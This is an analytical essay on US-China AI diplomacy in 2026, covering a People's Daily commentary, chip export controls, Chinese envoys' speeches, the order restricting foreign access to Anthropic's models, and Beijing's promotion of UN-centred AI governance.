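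The newspaper was more accommodating about rivalry than it had been in 2023. The Zhong Sheng commentary that year accepted that some competition was normal, but complained that certain Americans talked of little else and called competition a tributary beside the "mainstream" of common interests. The 2026 piece calls competition in AI "natural", says it should be healthy, and ends by urging the two countries to "manage competition", a phrase that Biden's officials had used for years and Beijing had disliked. The change probably comes from the summit. Another report on the same page quotes Ambassador Xie Feng as listing competition "within limits" among the aims for the relationship.

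Some Americans would agree with this part. In China Daily's *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro, an American technology policy analyst, called the competition "natural and healthy" because it drives progress. The disagreement is over what counts as unhealthy competition, and the People's Daily gives only American examples of it.

### The "AI Iron Curtain"

The commentary's most quoted line is that the world does not want to see an "AI Iron Curtain". Winston Churchill made "Iron Curtain" famous in 1946 as a name for the line dividing Soviet-controlled Europe from the West. Chinese commentators had adapted the phrase before. *Has the US Technological Iron Curtain Become a Lead Balloon?* (Yu, 2023) appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper after Huawei released a phone that American sanctions should have made difficult to build. *The US and China must avoid dropping a 'Silicon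 Curtain'* (Zhang, 2024) followed a year later.

The newspaper pairs the phrase with a less familiar one, "AI *quandi*" (人工智能圈地). *Quandi* means enclosing land, as when a landlord fences off a common field. Tian paraphrases it as carving AI up "into rival spheres of influence", which conveys the division but omits the accusation that someone is taking what belonged to everyone.

The People's Daily offers no evidence for what "the world" wants, but its complaint has some basis. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department withdrew Biden's rules on the worldwide spread of AI chips and brought in new measures. China Daily's *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* (2025) described the new measures as an attempt to stop other countries from dealing with China in AI chips. A month later, People's Daily Online (2025), the newspaper's website, objected that Washington was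 pressing other countries not to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and called this "economic bullying". Whatever it thinks of China, a country that wants to buy from both sides has reason to dislike such pressure.

### "Some people" in the United States

The newspaper then describes the obstacles, writing that "some people" on the American side see AI as a zero-sum game, in which one country can gain only what the other loses. It says they "politicise, instrumentalise and weaponise" the technology, in Tian's translation. "Weaponise" here means using other countries' need for American technology to pressure them, and does not refer to autonomous weapons.

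People's Daily blamed "some people" for export controls, although these are official US government policy and Trump could change them. This wording let the newspaper attack the policy without attacking the president with whom Xi had just reached an agreement.

There is some truth in the charge of zero-sum thinking. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump had said after the summit that it was hard to propose guardrails between competitors. But a government can restrict chips without thinking in zero-sum terms, for example because it believes that using them to design weapons is dangerous. Washington had also cleared some Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips that spring, and both sides would profit from that trade.

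The newspaper also calls the restrictions "protective measures", which suggests that their purpose is to shield American companies from competition. That description fits the chip controls badly, because they cost Nvidia sales in one of its largest markets and give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have. The newspaper itself says in the next sentence that the restrictions harm companies in both countries.

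### The case for the controls, and China's answer

The US government has defended the chip controls since October 2022 mainly on military grounds. It argues that China's armed forces can use advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to plan and fight faster, and that Chinese security agencies can use it for surveillance. Chips are easier to control than finished AI systems because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. American officials cannot reliably check who uses a chip once it is in China, so they do not consider it enough that the buyer is civilian.

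The other two restrictions on the newspaper's list, on investment and cloud computing, follow from the chip controls. American investors bring Chinese companies expertise and contacts as well as money, and since January 2025 the US Treasury has barred some investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and required investors to report others. The cloud restrictions apply because a company that cannot buy a chip can pay to use one over the internet, in a data centre in another country. Liang (2023), in *Why US Shouldn't Impose Technological Curbs on China*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Washington wanted to limit this to "close loophole in chip-export controls". Closing the loophole makes sense if the chip controls are justified, so most of the argument is about the chip controls themselves.

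Beijing generally answers that Washington stretches "national security" to cover ordinary commerce. Li Yan, who directs an institute for technology and cyber security studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, made this case to People's Daily Online (2026) on 25 June. Li argued that American efforts to block exchanges run against the way science progresses and win little support at home or abroad, so some Americans present China's AI industry as a threat to justify containing it.

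Chinese writers can also point out that the restrictions keep growing. Cai Cuihong's interview in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces them through three administrations. The first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence. Biden followed with his "small yard, high fence" policy, and the second Trump administration reportedly considered banning Chinese AI models altogether. In June 2026 Washington told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality and took both models offline worldwide. The policy is hard to describe as a "small yard" because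 America's allies and its own citizens also lost access for a time.

This history is a good reason to doubt that the controls will stay narrow, but it does not rebut the original military argument. Liang, writing in a Chinese state newspaper in 2023, granted that "national security concerns are important" before asking Washington to consider the benefits of openness, but the 1 June commentary makes no such concession. It also does not suggest how the United States could keep a chip sold to a Chinese internet company out of military use, which an American official would need to know before loosening the rules.

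### What the controls have done to Chinese computing

Chinese state media claim that the controls do serious damage, but also that export control "won't hold back China's high-tech development", in the words of a subheading in the 2025 People's Daily Online article. These claims are in tension, but both could be partly true if the controls made AI more expensive and slower to develop in China without stopping it, which is what the evidence mostly suggests.

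Chinese sources acknowledge a shortage of computing power. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones, and that Huawei compensated by linking many of them together. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his company was held back by the ban on advanced chips, never by money. Five days before the commentary appeared, Wang (2026) reported in the China Daily article *Economists call for closer Sino-US AI cooperation* that the United States still led in computing power, frontier research and large models, though China was catching up quickly.

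Other signs are harder to interpret. DeepSeek had its third major outage of the month in May 2026, and Chinese users asked online whether the company had enough computing power, according to ORCA's *NEWS IN CHINA*. Many attributed the crashes to growing pains in an industry where demand was soaring. A chip shortage would cause the same error messages as a sudden rush of users at a company with enough chips. The Fudan center also cites a 41 percent share for Chinese-made accelerators in the 2025 market. A larger share could mean that Chinese factories were producing many more chips, or that fewer foreign ones were arriving.

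Around 1 June the New York Times covered research into a Chinese company that was building AI to predict who might pose a political risk. According to the newspaper's summary, which the blogger mrgiorgi (2026) reproduced in *A.I*, the company had trouble developing the system during the period of American restrictions. If the restrictions caused the trouble, they served the purpose Washington gave for them, but the summary establishes only that the two happened at the same time.

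The controls have clearly not kept Chinese developers far behind the frontier. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, and Zhang presents it as part of a push for Chinese technology at every level, from software down to chips. Tsinghua CISS wrote in September that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released after V4, shocked Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models. Supporters of the controls can reply that these companies would have done even better with more chips, which is probably right, but nobody can measure by how much. Since the spring of 2026, Beijing has also contributed to the shortage by restricting imports of chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

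### Can safety be separated from chips?

Past experience suggests that the two governments can cooperate a good deal on safety without Washington loosening its controls, which weakens the newspaper's claim that the controls are an obstacle to the dialogue. Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons while the controls were in force. The later Cold War is an even clearer example. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union throughout that period, but Washington and Moscow still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons in 1972 and 1987.

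Chinese scholars have proposed many measures that do not depend on chips. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, written just before the summit, Xiao suggested more expert talks on the dangers of the most advanced systems, communication about major AI incidents, and joint discussion of how to test models. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University recommended a "modular" dialogue in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (2026). Dividing the dialogue into separate parts means that a dispute over one need not stop the others. Chen Qi of Tsinghua University told People's Daily Online in June that the countries could build trust by beginning with "non-sensitive areas", which seem unlikely to include chips.

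The case for a link is partly about trust. In the same article Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that misuse of the idea of security had badly damaged trust and made it harder for countries to work together on safety standards and risk assessment. Xiao similarly argued that if each side interprets every advance in AI as a loss for itself, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult "precisely when it is most necessary". This is plausible, because officials who think the other government is trying to hold their country back will be slow to tell it about an accident in their own laboratories. But American suspicions would have the same effect, and distrust would make cooperation harder without making it impossible.

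For some agreements the link is technical. To limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a single model, the two governments would have to count chips, or at least find out where the large clusters were. China, with fewer advanced chips, could reasonably fear that the limit would make its disadvantage permanent, and would want to discuss supply first. Nothing so ambitious was under discussion in June 2026. Bessent had talked about best practices and non-state actors, which the governments could deal with while still arguing about exports.

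There is no technical need to link safety and chips, but Beijing can do so as a bargaining tactic by refusing to discuss safety until it gets concessions on chips. Washington could do the same in reverse.

### China's own restrictions

The People's Daily does not mention that China restricts technology and investment too. On the day of the commentary, Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026) reported that Beijing was tightening its controls on investment abroad to protect its technology. *American Decline, Chinese Exposure* (2026), from the newsletter Sinification, describes a regulation on such investment that gives the force of law to rules ministries had issued over two decades. Under Articles 24 and 25, the government can blacklist foreign entities that discriminate against Chinese investors. It can cut them off from trade and investment connected with China and bar their staff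 from entering, working in or living in the country.

Five weeks earlier the planning agency had stopped Meta from buying Manus. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry had announced controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for many electronic goods. Under the rules, it would review exports case by case if they were for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. A month later the ministry suspended the rules for a year as part of a truce with Washington. China's internet censors also block ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not offer it there.

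Chinese officials would reply that most of these measures are defensive, which is fair for some of them. The blacklist is aimed at foreigners who discriminate first, and the United States had restricted chips for three years before China announced the rare-earth rules of October 2025. The Manus order is different because Meta was trying to buy Chinese technology, not withhold its own. Beijing judged that technology too important to leave to the market, as Washington does with chips. If the newspaper is right that such barriers go against the "objective laws" of technological development, the criticism applies to both governments.

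### A condition or a complaint?

On 3 June the consultancy Trivium China reported on the commentary under the headline *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). It described the planned dialogue as one about AI safety, which neither Guo nor the People's Daily had said. The word "conditions" also overstates the commentary, which says that "some practical obstacles" to cooperation remain and hopes that the American side will meet China halfway, but does not call lifting any restriction a precondition, set a date, or threaten to withhold anything. It presents cooperation on AI as a way of carrying out what Xi and Trump had agreed, and a Party newspaper would be unlikely to make Xi's own agreement depend on a further American concession.

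The newspaper had come closer to setting conditions in November 2023, when its Zhong Sheng column said that cooperation required "necessary conditions and atmosphere" and could not be a one-way street. The English version, People's Daily (2023), was titled "Dialogue, cooperation the only right choice for China, US". The following February, Global Times' *For the US, China is a partner rather than a foe* (2024) complained that the American "crackdown" on Chinese technology had made meaningful cooperation less certain. The two governments met in Geneva that May, although Washington had not lifted its technology controls.

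The grievances were also familiar. Liang had objected to cloud restrictions in 2023, and both China Daily and People's Daily Online had attacked the chip controls in 2025. The new element was that the commentary made the complaint as part of an argument for the dialogue. That gave Chinese negotiators a public basis for raising chips in the talks, as they had in Geneva. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after the 2023 summit, had warned that talks without common objectives could become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances", and the commentary does little to reduce that danger.

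Trivium's interpretation is more convincing if the conditions apply to results and not to the meeting itself. Beijing may have been willing to talk while the controls lasted but unwilling to agree to much. Later events only partly fit this. The governments opened their talks and reached agreements in September, and they were still arguing about chips in November.

### Mao Ning on 5 June

The Foreign Ministry repeated the commentary's message four days later, in answer to a question from CCTV. The reporter said that some Western media saw AI as a contest between China and the United States that would split the world into technological blocs, but that companies from both countries were working together on AI models and robots. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was "a new frontier for all humanity" and should not be "owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry",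 according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026).

Mao's remark may echo the People's Daily only in the ministry's English translation. Eight minutes before the time on the ministry's transcript, China Daily published its own translation, in which Mao calls AI "a new issue that humanity must face together" (Zhao 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). This wording suggests that Mao used a more ordinary expression than *xin jiangyu*, and that the ministry's translators chose "frontier". The shared phrase is therefore poor evidence that the ministry was deliberately taking up the newspaper's argument.

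The next sentence differs too. In Zhao's version, Mao says AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation", which seems to reject the competition that the People's Daily had just called natural. The ministry's "contest and rivalry" is vaguer. Mao was probably objecting to hostile competition, as the People's Daily did when it asked the two countries to get past a mentality of "competition and confrontation". But someone who read only the China Daily report could easily conclude that Beijing opposed all competition in AI.

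The People's Daily commentary called on the United States to join China in showing the responsibility of major powers, while Mao told the rest of the world that AI did not belong to major powers. She did not mention chips, investment or cloud computing, although a question about technological blocs gave her an opening to do so. She came closest when she called for a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development". Her answer is more authoritative than the commentary because she gave it from the ministry's podium, and its mildness is another reason to doubt that Beijing was setting terms for the talks.

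Mao did not mention the talks either. When CCTV asked about calls for more cooperation between China and the United States, she listed China's proposals to the whole world and said she hoped for deeper "exchanges and dialogue" at an international AI conference in Shanghai that July.

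## June 2026: the envoy's warning against "new disruptions" and complaints about US conduct

Mao's answer of 5 June was mild. Later that month Ambassador Xie Feng and state media complained more openly about American conduct, often judging it by what Xi and Trump had agreed in May. Xie's best-known phrase of this kind, a warning against "new disruptions", dates from November 2025, when he was talking about trade to the US-China Business Council. It is easy to misdate to June 2026 because he addressed the same council that month.

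### Where "new disruptions" comes from

The council represents American companies that do business with China. Xie spoke by video link to its conference in Shanghai on 3 November 2025. Xi and Trump had met in Busan a few days earlier, shortly after trade officials agreed a truce in Kuala Lumpur. Xie said the "pressing priority" was to carry out what the presidents and the trade officials had agreed. He called it unacceptable to "say one thing but do another, cause any new disruptions" or make zero-sum calculations, as Vanessa Cai (2025) reported in *China, US must take action after Xi-Trump summit, avoid 'new disruptions': envoy*.

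The sentence does not name a country or an offence, but Xie was probably thinking of that autumn's quarrel. In late September, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China's rare-earth controls followed ten days later, and the truce suspended both. China Daily listed drug control, farm trade and the cases of individual companies among the other matters the two sides had settled. Xie cannot have been warning against disrupting the AI dialogue, because the presidents did not agree to hold one until six months later.

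Xie used the phrase again at a business forum in Washington that December. He wanted American executives to urge a few politicians to "stop smearing China" and to create "positive energy, rather than new disruptions" for trade, according to CGTN (2025). State media made the same accusation about AI the following June.

Chinese envoys used language similar to "new disruptions" in June 2026 but did not apply it to AI. Chen Li, the consul general in New York, spoke of "frequent disruptions" in trade relations, according to the consulate's *Remarks by Chinese Consul General in New York Chen Li* (2026). On 17 June, Xie said that the two countries should resolutely remove *ganrao* (干扰), which means interference but could well be translated as "disruptions". He was describing how to put the new formula for the whole relationship into practice.

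### Xie's speeches after the summit

Xie first spoke about the summit again on 28 May, at the China Institute in America's centenary gala in New York. He said relations stood at a "historical crossroads" and admitted that there had been twists and turns. The Star's *China, US at 'historical crossroads', Beijing's envoy tells New York gala event* gave a less positive account of the summit, saying it had brought "no real change" on AI, semiconductors or Taiwan. That is a fair description of the two countries' policies, but it omits their agreement to hold talks.

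Xie's speech on 17 June was more substantial. *Chinese Ambassador Xie Feng calls for a new chapter* (Xu, 2026) reports that about 450 executives, officials and scholars attended the business council's annual gala in Washington. Xie told them that the summit had helped business in three ways: the new formula for relations made the future more predictable, contacts between the two countries had gained momentum, and there were new "platforms" for dialogue. His examples of these platforms were the planned boards of trade and investment and the intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

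Guo had not linked the dialogue to trade when he announced it on 19 May, and Bessent had described it as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Xie, however, presented it to the executives as one of the arrangements that would support their business. This suited his audience, since a company deciding whether to invest in China cares more about stable rules than about a protocol on terrorists. It also suited Beijing, which wanted the talks to cover AI's development as well as its dangers. Other Chinese diplomats used the dialogue similarly. In Chicago that summer, the consul general mentioned it while inviting Midwestern companies to a supply chain exhibition, according to *Remarks by Chinese Consul General in Chicago Wang Baodong* (2026).

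Xie's offers on trade were generous and a little playful. The two governments were discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and he proposed doubling that figure or even raising it to $300 billion. Goods trade between the countries totaled about $414 billion in 2025, according to Nayan Seth's *China's US envoy calls for 10-fold rise in tariff-free trade*, so the higher figure would cover nearly three quarters of it. The cuts were meant for "non-sensitive" products, and it is hard to see how Washington could classify that much of its trade with China as non-sensitive. Xie said he was giving a personal view, which let him please his audience without committing Beijing to a negotiating position.

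China News Service's *谢锋：工商界朋友既是中美关系巨轮"乘客"也是"水手"* (2026) reports that in the same speech Xie repeated China's four "red lines": Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. Chinese officials often cite the right to development when they object to technology restrictions. Xie also said that Washington should not use export controls, investment limits, antitrust investigations or its list of Chinese military companies as tools of suppression.

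Xie then said his audience would know the new relationship was real when Labubu, a Chinese toy that had become a craze abroad, no longer had to carry the label of "forced labour", and when American companies could choose Chinese partners without worrying about an overextended idea of national security. Both tests depend on what Americans do. In May, Guo had not said how anyone could tell whether a government was keeping to the formula.

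Xie's passage on AI drew heavily on the People's Daily commentary of 1 June. *中国驻美大使：让人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域、人类创新发展的新阶梯* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, took its text from the embassy's website. Xie warned against staking out territory and putting up another "Iron Curtain", asked companies to break down barriers between "technologies, markets and industries", and called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation, all of which had appeared in the commentary. He also said that AI must develop in an orderly way and that nobody should leave it to "grow wild". This is closer to a statement about risk than anything in Guo's announcement, but Xie did not say in this passage what might go wrong.

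Xie added a warning of his own, that the world must not see an "AI version of Star Wars". "Star Wars" was the nickname for President Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Critics objected that a country with a working shield might feel safe enough to strike first, which would have undermined strategic stability in the arms controllers' sense. The comparison suggests a military race in which one side tries to use AI to escape the other's deterrent. Xie did not develop the comparison at the business dinner, but he repeated it in September, and Caixin used it in the headline of its report on the 23rd.

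Xie also told the gala that the two countries should "make good use" of the AI dialogue "mechanism". No meeting had taken place by then.

### The complaint about "smearing"

The article that People's Daily Online published on 25 June was much less friendly. It first described the May agreement in words close to Guo's, then said that "despite this consensus" some American institutions, technology companies and politicians had "sought to smear China's AI industry in disregard of the facts". It gave four examples.

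The first was an advertising campaign. In early May the American journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that the organisation Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to run it through social media influencers. According to People's Daily Online, the influencers praised American AI and portrayed China's as a threat to national security, personal data, jobs and the well-being of young people.

Lu Chuanying, who helps run an institute for cyberspace governance at Tongji University in Shanghai, told the website that such campaigns were meant to push the US government towards harsher sanctions and to protect American companies' market share. Lu may well be right about the motive, since distrust of the competition helps a group that exists to promote American AI. But the motive doesn't settle whether the campaigns' claims were false, and the article quotes no advertisements that a reader could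 check.

Some of the claims have a basis. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Italy's data protection authority restricted the app in January 2025. The warnings about jobs and young people are a weaker case against China because they apply equally to American chatbots.

The second example was Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies had "illegally" obtained its data. Anthropic had complained about distillation and published figures for the fraudulent accounts and their exchanges with Claude. These figures are the most specific evidence behind any of the four examples, although Anthropic gathered them itself and competes with the companies it accused. People's Daily Online did not mention the figures, deny them or offer another explanation. It called the accusation a smear, when it could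 have made the more serious argument that distillation breaks a company's terms of use without necessarily breaking the law.

The website also objected to talk of a "China Shock 2.0". Economists use "China shock" to mean the loss of American factory jobs after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and "2.0" refers to the fear that Chinese high-tech industries will do similar damage. That fear is a forecast about trade that may be wrong, and much of it concerns goods such as electric cars.

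The last example was a bill in Congress, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, which would restrict cooperation with Chinese research institutions. Supporters of such bills generally argue that joint research can end up helping China's armed forces. Chinese scientists have good reason to object to the bill, but proposing a law is not a smear, and a few members of Congress cannot pass the bill alone.

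The dates are a bigger problem for the article. Anthropic made its accusation in February. People's Daily Online itself dates the talk of a second China shock to "the beginning of this year" and Lorenz's report to early May. All three began before Xi and Trump met in mid-May, so none began in defiance of what the two leaders agreed. The article gives no date for the bill.

To make a positive case for Chinese AI, the website said China holds more AI patents than any other country and has more than 6,000 AI companies. It also described useful work abroad, such as a translation system for earthquake relief in Myanmar and a weather warning system that China gave to Djibouti and Mongolia. These are reasonable things to be proud of and evidence against the view that Chinese AI is only a threat, but they don't show where DeepSeek keeps its users' data or how a developer trained its model.

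The scholars the website interviewed were more balanced than the rest of the article. Chen Qi said that the two countries' different political systems made "competition and concerns understandable", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the concerns are invented. Li Yan acknowledged that people were beginning to misuse large AI models. Zhang Linghan named misinformation, algorithmic discrimination and "potential autonomous risks", roughly the dangers of systems that act on their own. The People's Daily had been less specific about risk on 1 June.

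### Foreign access to Anthropic's models

The next day China Daily printed Wang and Zhang's piece about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on page 9. It was a signed opinion article, so it carries less authority than an editorial would. Wang and Zhang described the American demand that Anthropic suspend access for all foreign nationals as an echo of Cold War tactics. They called it "naive and futile" to try to restrict AI with "outdated export-control measures".

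Wang and Zhang write as critics, and parts of their account need confirmation from the people involved. They say that Washington cited national security. Only Anthropic can say whether it withdrew the models worldwide solely because checking users' nationality was difficult. The exact terms of the government's demand also matter, especially whether it took effect at once or left time to build a system of identity checks.

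An AI company can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from and can block whole countries on that basis, but nationality is harder to determine. A Chinese or French engineer in California looks to the company like any other Californian customer. American export law has long distinguished nationality from location, and can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A laboratory with a few hundred staff can apply such a rule by checking passports, but this is much harder for a service with millions of users.

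According to Wang and Zhang, Washington wanted Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and the company chose to cut off everyone. Washington did not order a worldwide shutdown in their account, but it bears most of the responsibility if its demand left Anthropic no other lawful option.

The episode is also weak evidence of hostility to China in particular. The demand covered all foreign nationals, including those of America's closest allies. Anthropic did not offer Claude in mainland China, so the people there who lost access were using the models against the company's rules. Chinese citizens living elsewhere did lose permitted access, as did users of other nationalities.

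Taking the model offline kept it from the people Washington was worried about, so "futile" is the wrong word for the immediate result. It also cut off American customers, which makes the measure look clumsy. Wang and Zhang have a stronger case if they mean the longer term. Chinese developers were releasing models that anyone could download, so a block on American models would at best delay the people it was aimed at, and it would give foreign companies a reason to choose a supplier whose service Washington could not switch off.

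The order supports the Chinese complaint that American restrictions keep spreading. But it also suggests that Washington took the danger of powerful models in the wrong hands seriously enough to hurt a leading American company. Bessent wanted to discuss that danger with Beijing.

### The May agreement as a standard for later conduct

Xie and People's Daily Online both said that the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" was not a slogan and had to mean actions in the same direction. Their statements, made eight days apart, are worded so similarly that both were probably following a common line. The argument is that the presidents agreed on a better relationship, which includes the AI dialogue, so an American who restricts Chinese technology or speaks badly of it is working against the agreement, and against Trump as well as Xi.

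Beijing had argued this way before. In November 2025 Xie said that the Busan summit was "not the finish line, but a new starting point" and that the two countries should act on its consensus as early as possible, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This approach lets Chinese diplomats avoid criticizing the president, as the People's Daily did by complaining about "some people", and present their own demands as things he has already accepted.

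In their published agreement on AI, the presidents had promised only to hold talks. An influencer campaign, a company's complaint about its competitors, an unpassed bill and an order that applies to all foreigners do not break that promise, though Beijing can reasonably say that they spoil the atmosphere.

The standard also applies unevenly to the two political systems, because the Communist Party controls the People's Daily, while Trump does not control Congress or Anthropic, let alone a private group's advertising campaign. If hostile statements about the other country's AI policy count against the agreement, Beijing is more directly responsible for an article accusing Washington of "wantonly setting up technological barriers" than Trump is for anything Lorenz uncovered.

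Beijing rarely applied the standard to itself. Xie's two tests concerned American conduct, and People's Daily Online did not mention any Chinese measure that might strain the relationship, such as the limits on imports of American chips. However, the wording of the November 2025 warning covered both sides, and Xie addressed his June call for action to people in both countries.

In a video message to the gala on 17 June, US Ambassador David Perdue welcomed progress on trade but also raised US concerns about regulatory restrictions and dependence on single suppliers, Xu reported. The concern about suppliers probably referred to rare earths, most of which China refines. On 25 June a reporter asked about progress on China's purchases of Boeing aircraft and American farm goods, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference June 25, 2026* (2026). The White House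 had listed both among the results of Trump's visit.

It is difficult to hold Beijing to the aircraft order because Guo declined to confirm it in May. It is also difficult to hold Washington to commitments on AI, because the White House had issued nothing more precise than the Foreign Ministry had.

In late July Bessent and Trade Representative Greer held a video call with Vice-Premier He Lifeng to prepare for Xi's visit to the United States. Bessent in turn pressed China, saying afterwards that he had told the vice-premier "we expect Beijing to fully meet its commitments", according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). By then the eight weeks within which Bessent had forecast the AI talks would start had passed, and neither government had publicly blamed the other for the delay.

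## Summer 2026: China promotes the United Nations while the dialogue waits

While the AI dialogue was delayed, Chinese officials told foreign audiences in Geneva, Shanghai and Xi'an that governments should make the rules for AI chiefly through the United Nations, which Beijing calls the "main channel" of global AI governance. Xi had taken a similar position in his 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

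### The case for the "main channel"

Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the Foreign Ministry, gave the fullest explanation on 21 August in Xi'an, to an audience that included the UN's deputy secretary-general. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), Sun called the UN the "most universal, representative and authoritative" international organisation and said developing countries should have more of a voice in it. Every country has a seat there, including those with no AI industry, so all of them could help write the rules that will apply to them. A year earlier, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025).

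The demand for equal benefits is partly about access to the technology. In December 2024 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that Beijing opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). These barriers almost certainly include the American chip controls. Fu also said that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI.

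Other countries have good reason to want a say. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the UN's new scientific panel on AI reported in July that the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent, which left about a tenth for everyone else. These figures also make China one of the few countries Fu was warning about. A vote on AI in the General Assembly does not give a country such as Nepal access to computing power, because the Assembly cannot make anyone sell chips to it.

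### Two speeches in Geneva

On 15 June Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, spoke at the start of three days of talks on military AI, the first such talks under UN auspices. Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and said all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This position is much broader than what Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. The summary does not specify which weapons are "relevant", and "human control" might include both a soldier who approves each strike and one who can only switch the system off.

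Shen wanted a framework based on consensus, with "universal participation". The meeting had neither. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend, Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measures, and the participants reached no consensus on what to do. Shen was more cautious about the UN than his colleagues were. He asked for it to play an "appropriate role" in military AI, which leaves Beijing free to decide later how large that role is.

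Three weeks later the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva. This annual meeting is separate from the US–China talks and open to all 193 member states. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 sent delegations. The United States took part this time, but only at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

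Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke on 6 July in a session on the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. He asked governments to uphold the UN as the main channel and to concentrate on "capacity building", meaning helping countries acquire the skills, networks and computers to use AI. He said they must abandon "the mindset of technological hegemony and barriers", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides*. He also defined digital sovereignty, unusually, as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides.

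The ministry's own summary, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), kept the definition but left out the line about hegemony. That makes it milder than the speech, though a short summary has to drop something, and Jia had not named the United States anyway.

Other speakers in the same session shared Jia's worry. Algeria's minister said only two countries were shaping AI while all the others followed. Pakistan's minister warned of two parallel AI ecosystems, with most nations permanently taking rules from others, and called for an end to the era of "you decide, we receive". In these speeches, China is one of the two powers, whereas Jia presented it as a partner of the countries left behind.

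### Xi at the World AI Conference

Xi made the case himself on 17 July, when he opened China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and for help to the Global South (developing countries).

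Xi was more specific about the dangers of AI than Guo had been in May. He wanted early warning and emergency response systems, and measures to "forestall loss of control". In the same passage he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", the standard Chinese objection to export controls.

Xi asked countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations", which is weaker than calling it the main channel. This was probably not a change of policy, since Jia had called the UN the main channel eleven days before, and Sun did so again in August while praising Xi's speech. But Xi's wording left more room for the institution he had come to celebrate, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according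 to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Chinese officials describe WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation. If it runs training courses and joint projects, it need not compete with the UN. But Xi said it would promote AI "development and governance", and if the Shanghai-based organisation began writing standards, it would be a second channel alongside the UN.

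He also announced that over five years China would provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and an AI weather warning system for 30 countries, and would set up application centres with six groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Beijing Review, 2026), the conference's closing document, called for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI, though its promises were more modest than its language.

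### Two powers and everyone else

All this fits poorly with a private dialogue between the world's two largest AI powers. If a few states should not set the rules, it is fair to ask why China was preparing to discuss AI with the United States, the state that matters most, in talks that excluded countries such as Algeria and Pakistan. In May, Guo had justified the talks by calling the two countries "leading AI powers". That argument relies on their strength, while the argument for the UN starts from the equality of states.

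For most of the summer, Chinese officials dealt with the problem by discussing the UN and the dialogue with Washington separately. Jia, Xi and Sun did not mention the dialogue in their speeches. Guo finally discussed the two together on 28 September, when a reporter asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for global governance. Xinhua reported that he reaffirmed the UN's role and called the talks an important "pathway" towards AI for all.

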